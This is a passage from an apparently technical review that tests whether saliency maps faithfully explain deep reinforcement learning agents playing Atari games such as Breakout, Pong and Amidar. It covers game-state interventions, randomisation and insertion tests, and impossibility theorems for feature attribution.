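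The map supports only part of this. It shows that blurring the ball in the current frame had little effect on the logits. But the blur doesn't change the agent's memory, so an agent that had tracked the ball until a moment ago could produce the same map as one playing a memorised sequence. The memory test described earlier doesn't distinguish the two, because the agent would need its memory either to track the ball or to keep its place in the sequence. A better test would have been to change the ball's direction in mid-flight and see whether the paddle followed. The map doesn't rule out the luring strategy either, since it covers one frame and the luring would have happened earlier.

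Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel by hitting the same part of the wall until the ball breaks through and bounces along the top, scoring quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel locations to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the far left of the wall went from dim to bright on the saliency map within 20 frames and stayed bright for the next 70. They described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode".

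The bright region was on the critic's map, which shows what affects the value estimate. A nearly finished tunnel means the agent will soon score many points, so the critic should respond to it whether or not the agent is aiming there. The actor's map, which shows what affects the choice of action, came to highlight the ball and paddle during training. Anyone who concludes that the agent aims at tunnels is assuming that the value estimate reflects a plan, that the paddle's movements carry out that plan, and that the network recognises tunnels in general rather than just a gap in one particular place.

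### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

To see how common such explanations were, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four kinds of saliency map. Three were the gradient, perturbation and object maps described earlier. The fourth kind, attention maps, comes from networks designed to weight parts of their input differently. In 11 of the papers, they found saliency maps used as the basis for 46 claims about agents. In all 46, highlighting was taken as a sign that the agent was focusing on that area, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further evidence.

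Two of the three claims were by Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who suspected that their agents had memorised what to do. They added a pellet next to a route that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third claim was by Rupprecht and colleagues (2018), who suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for air. They watched it play several games and saw it die mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

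The proportion of tested claims, 7%, depends heavily on a few papers. Of the 46 claims, 17 come from one paper by Yang and colleagues (2018), and eight come from Greydanus and colleagues, including the ones about Pong and Breakout. Two of the 11 papers (18%) included a test of an explanation, which is a higher proportion but still low.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) wrote that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy and shoots at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show that an agent had *not* misunderstood something. Researchers could test part of the claim by checking whether the agent fires at a diver when no enemy is near, but it would still be unclear whether "misunderstanding" correctly described the result.

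### Changing the picture and changing the game

Atrey and colleagues explain the problem with a causal diagram. The game keeps a state, which includes the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks. A drawing routine turns the state into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into logits. The agent uses the logits to choose an action, which changes the state. Behaviour such as tunnelling appears only after many rounds of this loop.

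Saliency methods usually alter pixels, which can produce images that no game state could. The network's response to such images may reveal little about how it handles real ones. Atrey and colleagues instead altered the game state, using ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state researchers can edit.

They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
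| Distortion | Only the pixels | Blurring the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the game state, but not the concept being studied | Mirroring the Breakout screen, which keeps the tunnel but moves it to the other side |
| Fat-hand | The concept being studied as well | Teleporting the player while studying how it reacts to nearby enemies |

How a change is classified depends on the claim. Atrey and colleagues tried mirroring only the bricks, and also mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together. Mirroring only the bricks preserves the tunnel but changes the ball's position relative to it, which matters if the claim is about aiming. Mirroring all three avoids this problem.

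They also recommend writing every claim in the same form:

{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

For Breakout, the argument is that because the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should remain salient when the tunnel is moved, because what the agent has learned doesn't change after training.

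Atrey and colleagues tested three claims, one about Breakout and two about Amidar, a Pac-Man-like game in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. They trained the agents with A2C, an actor-critic method, and made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps of the same altered states. They measured an object's saliency by averaging the map over a box around it.

### The tunnel that lost its highlight

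In the original Breakout frame, the map strongly highlighted the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel, and mirroring the ball and paddle as well didn't restore it. They then shifted the bricks sideways a few pixels at a time. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left, but the pattern did not reverse.

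They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location, so the tunnel alone could not explain it. This is good evidence that this agent had no general concept of a tunnel, at least in this frame, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong. The network may have learned that a gap in one part of the wall leads to a lot of points, without learning anything about gaps elsewhere. In that case its output would depend more on the bricks in the original frame than in the mirrored one, and an accurate map should show that difference.

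The network's design makes this plausible. Its convolutional layers can detect a pattern anywhere on the screen, but its later layers have separate weights for each location. The network may therefore respond differently to a tunnel on the right than to one on the left, particularly if tunnels rarely appeared on the right during training. Moving the tunnel by editing the game state always produces a normal picture, but that picture may still be unfamiliar to the agent.

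The experiment also tested only part of the claim, because Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency but not where the agent hit the ball. An agent could aim at the moved tunnel while the map highlighted something else. They could have tested the aiming directly by letting the agent play on from the altered positions and counting how often the ball reached the tunnel.

### Changing the score in Amidar

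In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. This was surprising because a person could ignore the score and play just as well. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. Enemies in Amidar move predictably, so an agent that repeats the same route will see the same scores at the same places and could learn which action goes with each score.

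Researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, had the agent play 50 games with each change, and recorded the first 1,000 time steps. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, typically because it died earlier. The two that made the score vary erratically seem to have reduced the reward most. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern.

The researchers also checked whether reward and saliency departed from normal at the same times. The table shows the correlations between these departures, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

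| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Changed to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Frozen for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counted down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All the correlations are weak. Even at the largest, 0.286, one departure accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The main text of the paper says that only one of the four correlations for object saliency is statistically significant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. Neither count is good evidence of a relationship, because the p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, although the total reward is nearly the same from one step to the next. The researchers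 also set the saliency to zero and stopped the reward from growing once an agent had died, which could create a correlation by itself.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that an agent can behave very differently while its saliency map stays much the same. They are right, and this is a good reason not to predict behaviour from a map. But an accurate map of this agent should look much as theirs did. Suppose the agent uses the score to look up its next action. If it sees a false score, it will look up the wrong action and play badly, but it will depend on the score as much as before, so the score should stay salient.

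Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, and the agent played worse. This is evidence that the agent used the score, which the map had highlighted. It is more direct evidence about an existing agent than Song and colleagues' Sonic experiments, in which maps also highlighted the scoreboard, because those experiments relied on newly trained agents.

It is unclear how the agent used the score. It may have used the score to find its place on a memorised route, but a frozen score would be as useless for this as a random one. If the random score did more harm, its sudden jumps may have disrupted the network in some other way. The saliency map helped the researchers find that the agent depended on the score, but it could not have shown which explanation was right.

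### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third claim was based on enemies seeming to be highlighted when they came close to the player, as one might expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured the saliency of all five enemies and their distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured saliency again. In the table, a negative correlation means that an enemy was more salient when it was closer.

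| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, ordinary play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 | −0.191 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 |

The paper prints the first figure for enemy 2 as −0.298, almost certainly a misprint, since the reported p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030.

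With object saliency, moving the enemies had no significant effect. In ordinary play, saliency correlated significantly with distance only for enemies 3 and 4, and in opposite directions. Judging from the published p-values, the researchers had only about 110 to 150 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5 after moving them, so those correlations are uncertain by nearly 0.2 either way. That is precise enough to suggest that distance alone didn't cause the correlation of −0.275 for enemy 4 in ordinary play, but distance could still have a weaker effect.

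The paper says the other two methods showed no correlation either, but its appendix contradicts this. In ordinary play, perturbation saliency was significantly higher for all five enemies when they were closer, so viewers who noticed the pattern may well have been right about what was on the screen. After the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was significant for only one of them (−0.126, p = 0.01). For gradient saliency, the appendix lists every correlation and p-value after the move as exactly zero, which a normal regression can't produce.

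The blurring may explain some of the pattern. Its mask is wide enough that blurring an enemy beside the player also blurs the player, which is nearly always salient. An enemy could therefore be highlighted as it approached even if the agent ignored it. Object saliency avoids this problem by removing one object at a time, which might be why it showed no consistent pattern.

None of this shows whether the agent avoids enemies. The researchers measured straight horizontal and vertical distance, but in a maze, a distant enemy in the same passage can be more dangerous than a close one in the next passage. An agent that avoids enemies well might therefore respond to their routes instead of their distance. As in Breakout, the researchers didn't measure the behaviour the claim describes, which here is how often the agent escaped.

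### Was the map wrong, or the conclusion?

A researcher could check whether a map is faithful by editing the game state to change the highlighted object, then measuring how much the logits or the value estimate changed. In Breakout, this would mean filling in the tunnel in both the original and the mirrored frame. If that changed the output much more in the original, the map correctly highlighted the tunnel only there. Atrey and colleagues instead measured whether the saliency changed, which tests the human explanation more than it tests the map.

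Their best evidence is therefore about how people interpret maps. In each case, someone inferred from a highlighted area what the agent had learned, and the prediction based on that inference either failed or was too vague to explain the result. The possible spillover from the blur is the clearest candidate for a fault in a map itself. The next section covers another way to look for faults, which is to randomise the network's weights and see whether the map changes.

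Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore ideas about an agent, not to explain it. Their experiments support this advice. They also write that the maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two games and one kind of agent. They chose that kind of agent arbitrarily because their aim was to demonstrate a method. Unlike the agents of Greydanus and colleagues, theirs had no memory, and Atrey and colleagues warn that their approach would not suit repeated changes to an agent that can remember earlier ones. The original Pong and Breakout explanations therefore remain untested on the agents they described.

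### Pong agents that follow the opponent

Other researchers have since changed Pong itself to find out what agents rely on. The first sign of a problem appeared by accident in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), when researchers were training an agent to play against people in an interactive display. Agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball soon won by the full 21 points. But against a human, or an opponent that followed the ball only when it was approaching, they did no better than an agent choosing actions at random. The researchers suspected that the agents had been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

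Delfosse and colleagues found the same dependence in 2024 when they made the opponent's paddle invisible, as described earlier. An agent might fail that test only because it had never seen a screen with a missing paddle, so they made another version, LazyEnemy, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Every object looks normal, but the opponent's height no longer indicates the ball's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that agents also did worse when the opponent behaved differently, so the missing paddle alone is unlikely to have caused the failure.

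An agent can play Pong without knowing the opponent's position. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs of their decision-tree agent and retrained it, it could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible paddle. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports a similar result for small networks that received the positions of the paddles and ball as numbers. Networks retrained without the opponent's position could still win every game. The original agents had learned to use the opponent's position because it worked, and perhaps because it was more reliable than the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the Atari screen.

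The saliency maps didn't reveal the problem beforehand, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed consistent with good play. Delfosse and colleagues say their results cast doubt on how faithful such maps are. The failures don't prove that the maps were wrong, though, because an agent can depend on the opponent's paddle and still make some use of the ball. Testing whether the agent uses the ball would require changing the ball's path while keeping the opponent's movements the same.

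A simplified example shows how the problem can stay hidden. Suppose two agents each move their paddle to a height calculated from the heights of the opponent and the ball:

- Agent A: 0.8 × opponent + 0.2 × ball
- Agent B: 0.2 × opponent + 0.8 × ball

When the opponent follows the ball closely, the opponent and the ball might both be at height 50, and both agents move to 50. The agents play identically, and an accurate map highlights the opponent and the ball for each agent. If the opponent instead stops at height 20 while the ball is at 50, Agent A moves to 26 and misses the ball by a wide margin. Agent B moves to 44, which may be close enough to hit it.

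The two maps would differ in how brightly they highlighted each object, which a careful viewer might notice. But brightness is an unreliable guide because, as Beylier and colleagues note, it can also depend on an object's size, colour and edges. The opponent's paddle is much larger than the ball, so there is more of it to light up.

The maps could still have helped researchers decide what to test. They highlighted only three moving objects, so changing each one in turn would soon have revealed the agent's dependence on the opponent. But people have little reason to run such tests when a map looks sensible. Researchers ran one in Amidar because the map highlighted the score, which seemed odd.

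### Agents that fail when the game gets easier

The altered versions of Pong are part of a larger collection called HackAtari. The Atari games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in the game's memory while the agent plays. To make the lazy opponent, it keeps resetting the opponent to its previous height while the ball is moving towards the agent. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 224 on 33 games.

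Blüml and colleagues used the collection to test whether agents could cope with games that were easier, or at least no harder, than the originals. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, all the cars stand still, and one variation of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. The researchers tested several kinds of agent on 17 games, and every kind did significantly worse overall on the altered versions. Even IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games they examined most closely.

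People's average scores rose on the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. More than 120 non-experts took part (the paper gives both 128 and 134). Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. This order favours people somewhat, because they could go on learning and the agents could not, but practice can't explain why the agents got worse.

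These results show that agents often depend on details that people can do without. Blüml and colleagues didn't compare the agents' scores with saliency maps, so the results don't show how often a map would have revealed the problem. They argue that maps can identify the important parts of a screen but not the reasoning behind a choice. In the Freeway variation, for example, a map might correctly highlight the cars without showing whether the agent relied on their positions or on the way they usually move. Only an agent that relied on their usual movement should have trouble when the cars stop.

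A lower score doesn't show why an agent failed either. Some of the variations change colours, and others change several features of the game at once, so an agent might fail because it had learned a shortcut or because the new screen disrupted the network in a way that had little to do with its normal strategy. The lazy Pong opponent is more informative than most of the variations because it separates two cues that nearly always occur together.

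### When saliency matched the agents' failures

In experiments by Beylier and colleagues, saliency matched the effects of changing the game. They added up the saliency of each object's pixels and averaged the totals over 50 frames, rather than interpreting single frames. They used layer-wise relevance propagation and repeated the main analyses with two gradient methods and a perturbation method.

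Researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, which choose actions by estimating Q-values, and about 20% in agents trained with the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display or the wall above the bricks, which had received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

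This is some of the best evidence that saliency can indicate what an agent depends on, and it is more convincing because the other colour changes didn't affect scores. But the two groups of agents also differed in how they learned, so something else about DQN and QR-DQN might have made them sensitive to new colours. The test also doesn't show whether an agent that depends on the bricks' appearance uses the bricks to plan a tunnel.

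In a second experiment, the researchers wrote a version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned points only from the first ball, while others could also earn points by hitting the second ball with the paddle. The researchers gave 20 agents of each type 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents usually went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference.

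One could have predicted most of this from the rewards alone. But agents rewarded only for the first ball still had some saliency on the second, and they sometimes went for it in the trials, so the map showed a distraction that one would not have expected from the rewards.

Beylier and colleagues asked simpler questions than the ones behind the tunnel story, such as which agents depend more on the bricks and which ball an agent prefers. Answering them requires no assumptions about what the agent understands or plans. But the researchers say saliency totals alone can't establish whether an agent uses a highlighted object, so they also changed the games.

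## Do saliency maps pass automated tests of accuracy?

Changing a game requires an editable copy of it and a separate experiment for each claim. Researchers have also devised automated tests that can run on thousands of screens without game edits or human participants. One test scrambles the network and checks whether the map changes. Another hides the screen and uncovers the most salient pixels first. These tests can show that a map has little to do with the network, but they can't show that a map is accurate. Researchers have applied them to only some of the maps shown in the user studies.

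### Scrambling the network

Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map stays the same when random numbers replace the weights, it can't be showing what the network learned. Their main test randomises the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and after each step compares a new map of the same image with the original. A second test compares the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise.

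Gradient saliency passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its maps of a bird photograph barely changed even when every layer was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

Rosynski and colleagues used guided backpropagation to argue that their Seaquest agent had memorised its behaviour. Their map showed one fish much brighter than the others, which an edge detector wouldn't do, so it may still have contained some information about the agent. Making the same map with random weights would show whether the difference in brightness came from training.

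People can easily miss a failure. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in its map after randomising several blocks of the network's layers, even though the pattern of positive and negative scores was no longer related to the original.

Even a method that coloured pixels arbitrarily, using the weights as random numbers, would easily pass the test. Failing doesn't always show that a method is inaccurate, either. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a paper about explaining models of time series, cites a finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the test's result depends on the data and shouldn't be the only basis for comparing methods. For example, if an image is a white digit on a black background, some methods will highlight the digit almost regardless of the weights. Many Atari screens also consist of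 small objects on a black background.

### One map for two actions

Huber and colleagues ran the test on the "regular" Ms. Pac-Man agent from their user study, using 1,000 game states. The agent's network has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, and the last layer outputs the Q-values. The maps changed as more layers became random, so they depended on what the agent had learned. But they reflected the fully connected layers poorly, and the researchers concluded that the maps don't discriminate between actions.

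The z⁺-rule, which passes relevance back through those two layers, may explain why. Suppose three neurons contribute 6, 3 and −5 to the Q-value for left, and 6, 3 and −1 to the Q-value for right. The totals are 4 and 8, so the agent goes right, solely because of the third neuron. But the rule ignores negative contributions, so for both actions it gives two-thirds of the relevance to the first neuron, a third to the second and none to the third. The map for right is twice as bright as the map for left but otherwise identical.

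Such a map could show which parts of the screen raised the agent's expected reward, but not why the agent turned right. This may be one reason the maps did so little to help participants identify the agents' goals. Huber and colleagues note that maps that distinguish between actions often have other drawbacks, such as being noisy or leaving out some of the network's layers.

### The blur map and the output layer

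In a separate benchmark, Huber and colleagues tested five kinds of perturbation map. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and used 1,000 states from each game. The five methods were:

- Occlusion Sensitivity, which slides a small square over the screen and records how much the Q-value of the chosen action falls
- Noise Sensitivity, the benchmark's name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues
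- SARFA
- RISE, which covers the screen with thousands of random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible
- LIME, which divides the screen into patches, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results

Most of the maps changed considerably when the researchers randomised the network. The main exception was the blur map, which changed little when they randomised only the output layer. To find out why, they tried two modifications. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, made the map depend far more on the output layer.

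A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose blurring a spot changes the activity of the last hidden layer by a vector Δh. The output layer multiplies this by its weights W, so the blur score is S = ½‖WΔh‖². If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are k actions, the average score is

½kσ²‖Δh‖².

Even with random output weights, the map roughly shows how much each spot affects the hidden layer, so it may look much like the original map. A map of signed scores for one action tends to lose this resemblance, because those scores average zero under random weights.

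This problem matters more for some uses of the map than for others. In the hint-pixel survey, students needed to see that the overfit agent responded to the dots, and a map of disturbances in the hidden layer could show that. The same map would be much less useful for explaining why an agent went left instead of right.

LIME also seemed to fail on one measure of similarity, but probably only because its maps of a given screen always use the same patches. The patch edges therefore match even when the scores inside them don't.

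### Uncovering the screen a little at a time

Insertion and deletion tests check whether the most salient pixels have the largest effect on the output. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes them, the insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the pixels in order of saliency. The deletion test starts with the original image and sets pixels to zero, starting with the most salient. If the map is good, the output should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion. The score for each test is the area under the curve of the output as the pixels change.

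Suppose an output is 0 when the screen is hidden and 1 when it is fully visible, and the test uncovers a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map, the output goes 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1, which gives an area under the curve of 0.75. With another, it goes 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 1, which gives 0.25. The first map was better at ranking the important pixels first.

For an agent, the result depends on whether the test tracks the whole Q-value or only the advantage. Uncovering the score display might raise every Q-value without affecting the agent's choice. A map that ranks the display first would then do well if the test tracks the Q-value and badly if it tracks the advantage. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* tracks the policy instead, and fills the hidden pixels with a reference value chosen for each game.

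Huber and colleagues ran the insertion test on both the Q-value and the advantage, uncovering about 1.2% of the pixels at each step. They left out the deletion test because it is so similar to how perturbation maps are made. The table shows the average areas when the hidden pixels were black, with the Q-value result first and the advantage second. The two results are on different scales, so each can be compared only with results for the same measure and game.

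| Map | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 / 1.23 | 3.16 / 0.02 | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.01 / 0.28 |
| Blur | 0.66 / 0.15 | 3.04 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| SARFA | 0.83 / 1.70 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| RISE | 1.01 / 0.21 | 3.39 / 0.29 | 2.40 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.21 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 / 0.67 | 6.12 / 0.71 | 3.25 / 0.26 | 1.11 / 0.29 |
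| Random order of pixels | 0.53 / 0.06 | 2.13 / 0.07 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.56 / 0.13 |

SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout. Occlusion did best on the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and versions of LIME did best in the other two games. The researchers recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action and Occlusion or RISE for explaining the value of the situation. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the in-game score, though all the other methods regularly did. The blur map was only slightly better than a random order in most of these comparisons.

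The ranking fell apart when random noise replaced the black pixels. For the advantage, no method beat a random order in Frostbite or Space Invaders. The researchers then changed how two of the methods hid pixels when making the maps:

| Ms. Pac-Man | Test with black pixels | Test with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares (Q-value) | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares (Q-value) | 0.32 | 2.98 |
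| SARFA with black circles (advantage) | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurring (advantage) | 0.23 | 1.12 |

The high scores in the main table are therefore partly due to the method hiding pixels in the same way as the test. Poor settings are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that did well on the insertion tests. Perhaps no single map could do well on all the versions, since an agent may respond differently to a missing ghost than to a noisy one.

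The partly uncovered screens are also unlike anything in the game. The agents sometimes gave a completely hidden screen a higher Q-value than the original screen, so the Q-value could fall even as relevant pixels were uncovered.

A map can score well on automated tests even if people can't use it. SARFA had the best advantage score in Ms. Pac-Man, but participants in Towers and colleagues' study could only guess at an agent's goal from SARFA maps of that game.

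### Newer ways to check

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison for agents. Beylier and colleagues built a related check into their study of saliency during training. They used the same screens throughout, so any change in the maps had to come from the network's weights rather than the size or colour of the objects. This works like the randomisation test in reverse, because the network starts with random weights and gradually learns.

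In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) address the lack of a known right answer by rebuilding the Atari console in software. Their version matches the reference version's memory and screen exactly on 64 games, and it lets researchers compute gradients through the console itself. Researchers could use a saliency method to identify which bytes of memory affected a pixel, then check the result against the console's known workings. The paper demonstrates this only for the path from the joystick to the screen. The gradients are also approximations, because a digital machine's on-off decisions have no useful derivative. Even if a method explained the console correctly, that wouldn't show that it could explain a trained agent, whose inner workings are unknown.

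### Do agents look where people look?

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared blur maps with human gaze in six Atari games. They trained agents with PPO and took 100 screens from each game. To predict where humans would look, they used a neural network trained on eye-tracking data from expert players.

The agents' maps had an average correlation with the predicted gaze of 0.170 before training and 0.320 after. During training, the resemblance rose along with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.813 between the two. The increase in resemblance is evidence that blur maps depend partly on what the agent has learned. But more than half of the final correlation was present before training, presumably because both people and untrained networks respond to visible objects.

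A resemblance to human gaze doesn't show that a map is faithful. If the agent relied on something people ignore, such as the hint pixels, a faithful map would match human gaze less well, as with the chess experts' choices. The correlation with the score doesn't show that the maps are faithful either, because training could improve both play and the resemblance even if the maps were inaccurate.

Gaze is also an imperfect record of the information people use. Guo and colleagues point out that players can keep an object in mind without looking at it, so an agent's map may differ from a player's gaze even when the agent and the player rely on the same information.

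In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps were closer to human gaze just before the agents lost a life than during ordinary play. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agents attended to the right objects but made the wrong decisions. That could be true, but it assumes that the maps correctly show what the agents used. The researchers recommend forming hypotheses from the maps and then testing them by changing the game.

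### What a mathematical proof rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some methods can't reliably answer a basic question: what happens to the output if a feature changes a little? The proof covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black screen:

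φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − average of f(baseline).

It is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose a model's only input is one pixel, and its output is 4 when the pixel is black and 10 at the pixel's current brightness of 0.5. Any complete method must give the pixel a score of 6, whether the output is rising, falling or flat around 0.5. A user therefore can't tell from the score which of these models they have.

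The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, and that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are usually flexible enough. Under these assumptions, any rule for reading the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

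When the scores are used to detect whether a model responds to a feature, sensitivity is the chance of detecting a model that does, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that a model doesn't. In the worst case, a rule with 90% sensitivity can have at most 10% specificity, which is no better than answering "yes" at random 90% of the time. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that the scores will beat random guessing, but it doesn't show that they are useless for every trained network.

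The researchers therefore also tested real networks. On three sets of images, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, and so did gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. These tests concerned small changes to single pixels, but someone watching a game usually wants to know about whole objects.

None of the saliency maps in the game studies clearly falls under the theorem. Object saliency, the blur method, SARFA and Anderson and colleagues' attribute maps score each change separately, and their scores don't have to add up to the required difference. Chess pieces also don't vary continuously. Layer-wise relevance propagation comes closest, but its scores add up to the Q-value rather than to the difference from a baseline. Falling outside the theorem isn't evidence of accuracy, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked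 out mathematically when perturbation methods are reliable. They show that changing the input and running the model many times, possibly thousands, can answer some questions reliably.

Other proofs concern correlated features, which tend to occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it always puts one feature ahead of another. For example, the two imaginary Pong agents play equally well but depend mainly on different objects, so no single ranking can be right for both. Each agent can still have an accurate map, but a map of one may be misleading about the other.

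### Tests of the maps that participants saw

The table lists the published tests relevant to the maps in the user studies. "Other agents" means that researchers tested the method only on agents that participants did not see.

| User study | Map | Randomisation test | Insertion or deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues, Breakout | Blur | Other agents: depends little on the output layer | Other agents: usually slightly better than random order with black pixels |
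| Iyer and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man | Object saliency | None known | None known |
| Anderson and colleagues, strategy game | Changes to objects' attributes | None known | None known |
| Huber and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Same agent: depends on the weights but barely distinguishes between actions | None known |
| Puri and colleagues, chess | SARFA with piece removal | None known for chess | None known for chess |
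| Towers and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man | SARFA | Other agents: passed | Other agents: good for the advantage if the test hides pixels as the map does |
| Zuo and colleagues, three games | VisionMask | None known | Both, by the method's developers |

Occlusion Sensitivity resembles object saliency, since both hide something and measure the change in the chosen action's Q-value. Its good results are mildly encouraging for Iyer and colleagues' maps, although hiding a square patch of the image differs from removing a whole object, such as a ghost. The chess maps would need a different kind of randomisation test because Stockfish 10 has no neural network. A researcher could alter the numbers in its hand-designed scoring formula and check whether the SARFA maps change.

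## Do other explanations help people more than saliency maps?

Some other explanations probably help people more than saliency maps, but few experiments have tested them side by side. When Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal, they were 30 percentage points more accurate with a video from the agent's training than with a saliency map. Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars together, but couldn't clearly separate their effects. Counterfactual images have done well in studies without a saliency group, as have reward bars shown with selected moments of play. These can only be compared with saliency maps across studies that used different agents, questions and scoring.

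### How to make a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image is a slightly changed game screen on which the agent would act differently. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) describe a Pac-Man agent that doesn't take the fastest path to a pill. It might be avoiding a ghost or might not recognise the path. In the counterfactual image, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the path, which suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost. A saliency map might also highlight the ghost, but it wouldn't show where the agent would go without it.

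The first method for drawing such images for deep agents comes from Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. It trains several networks on recordings of the agent's play:

1. An encoder squeezes the screen into 16 numbers. Another network tries to guess the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make it fail. The 16 numbers then describe the screen without the details that affect the agent's choice.
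2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to work out the missing details.
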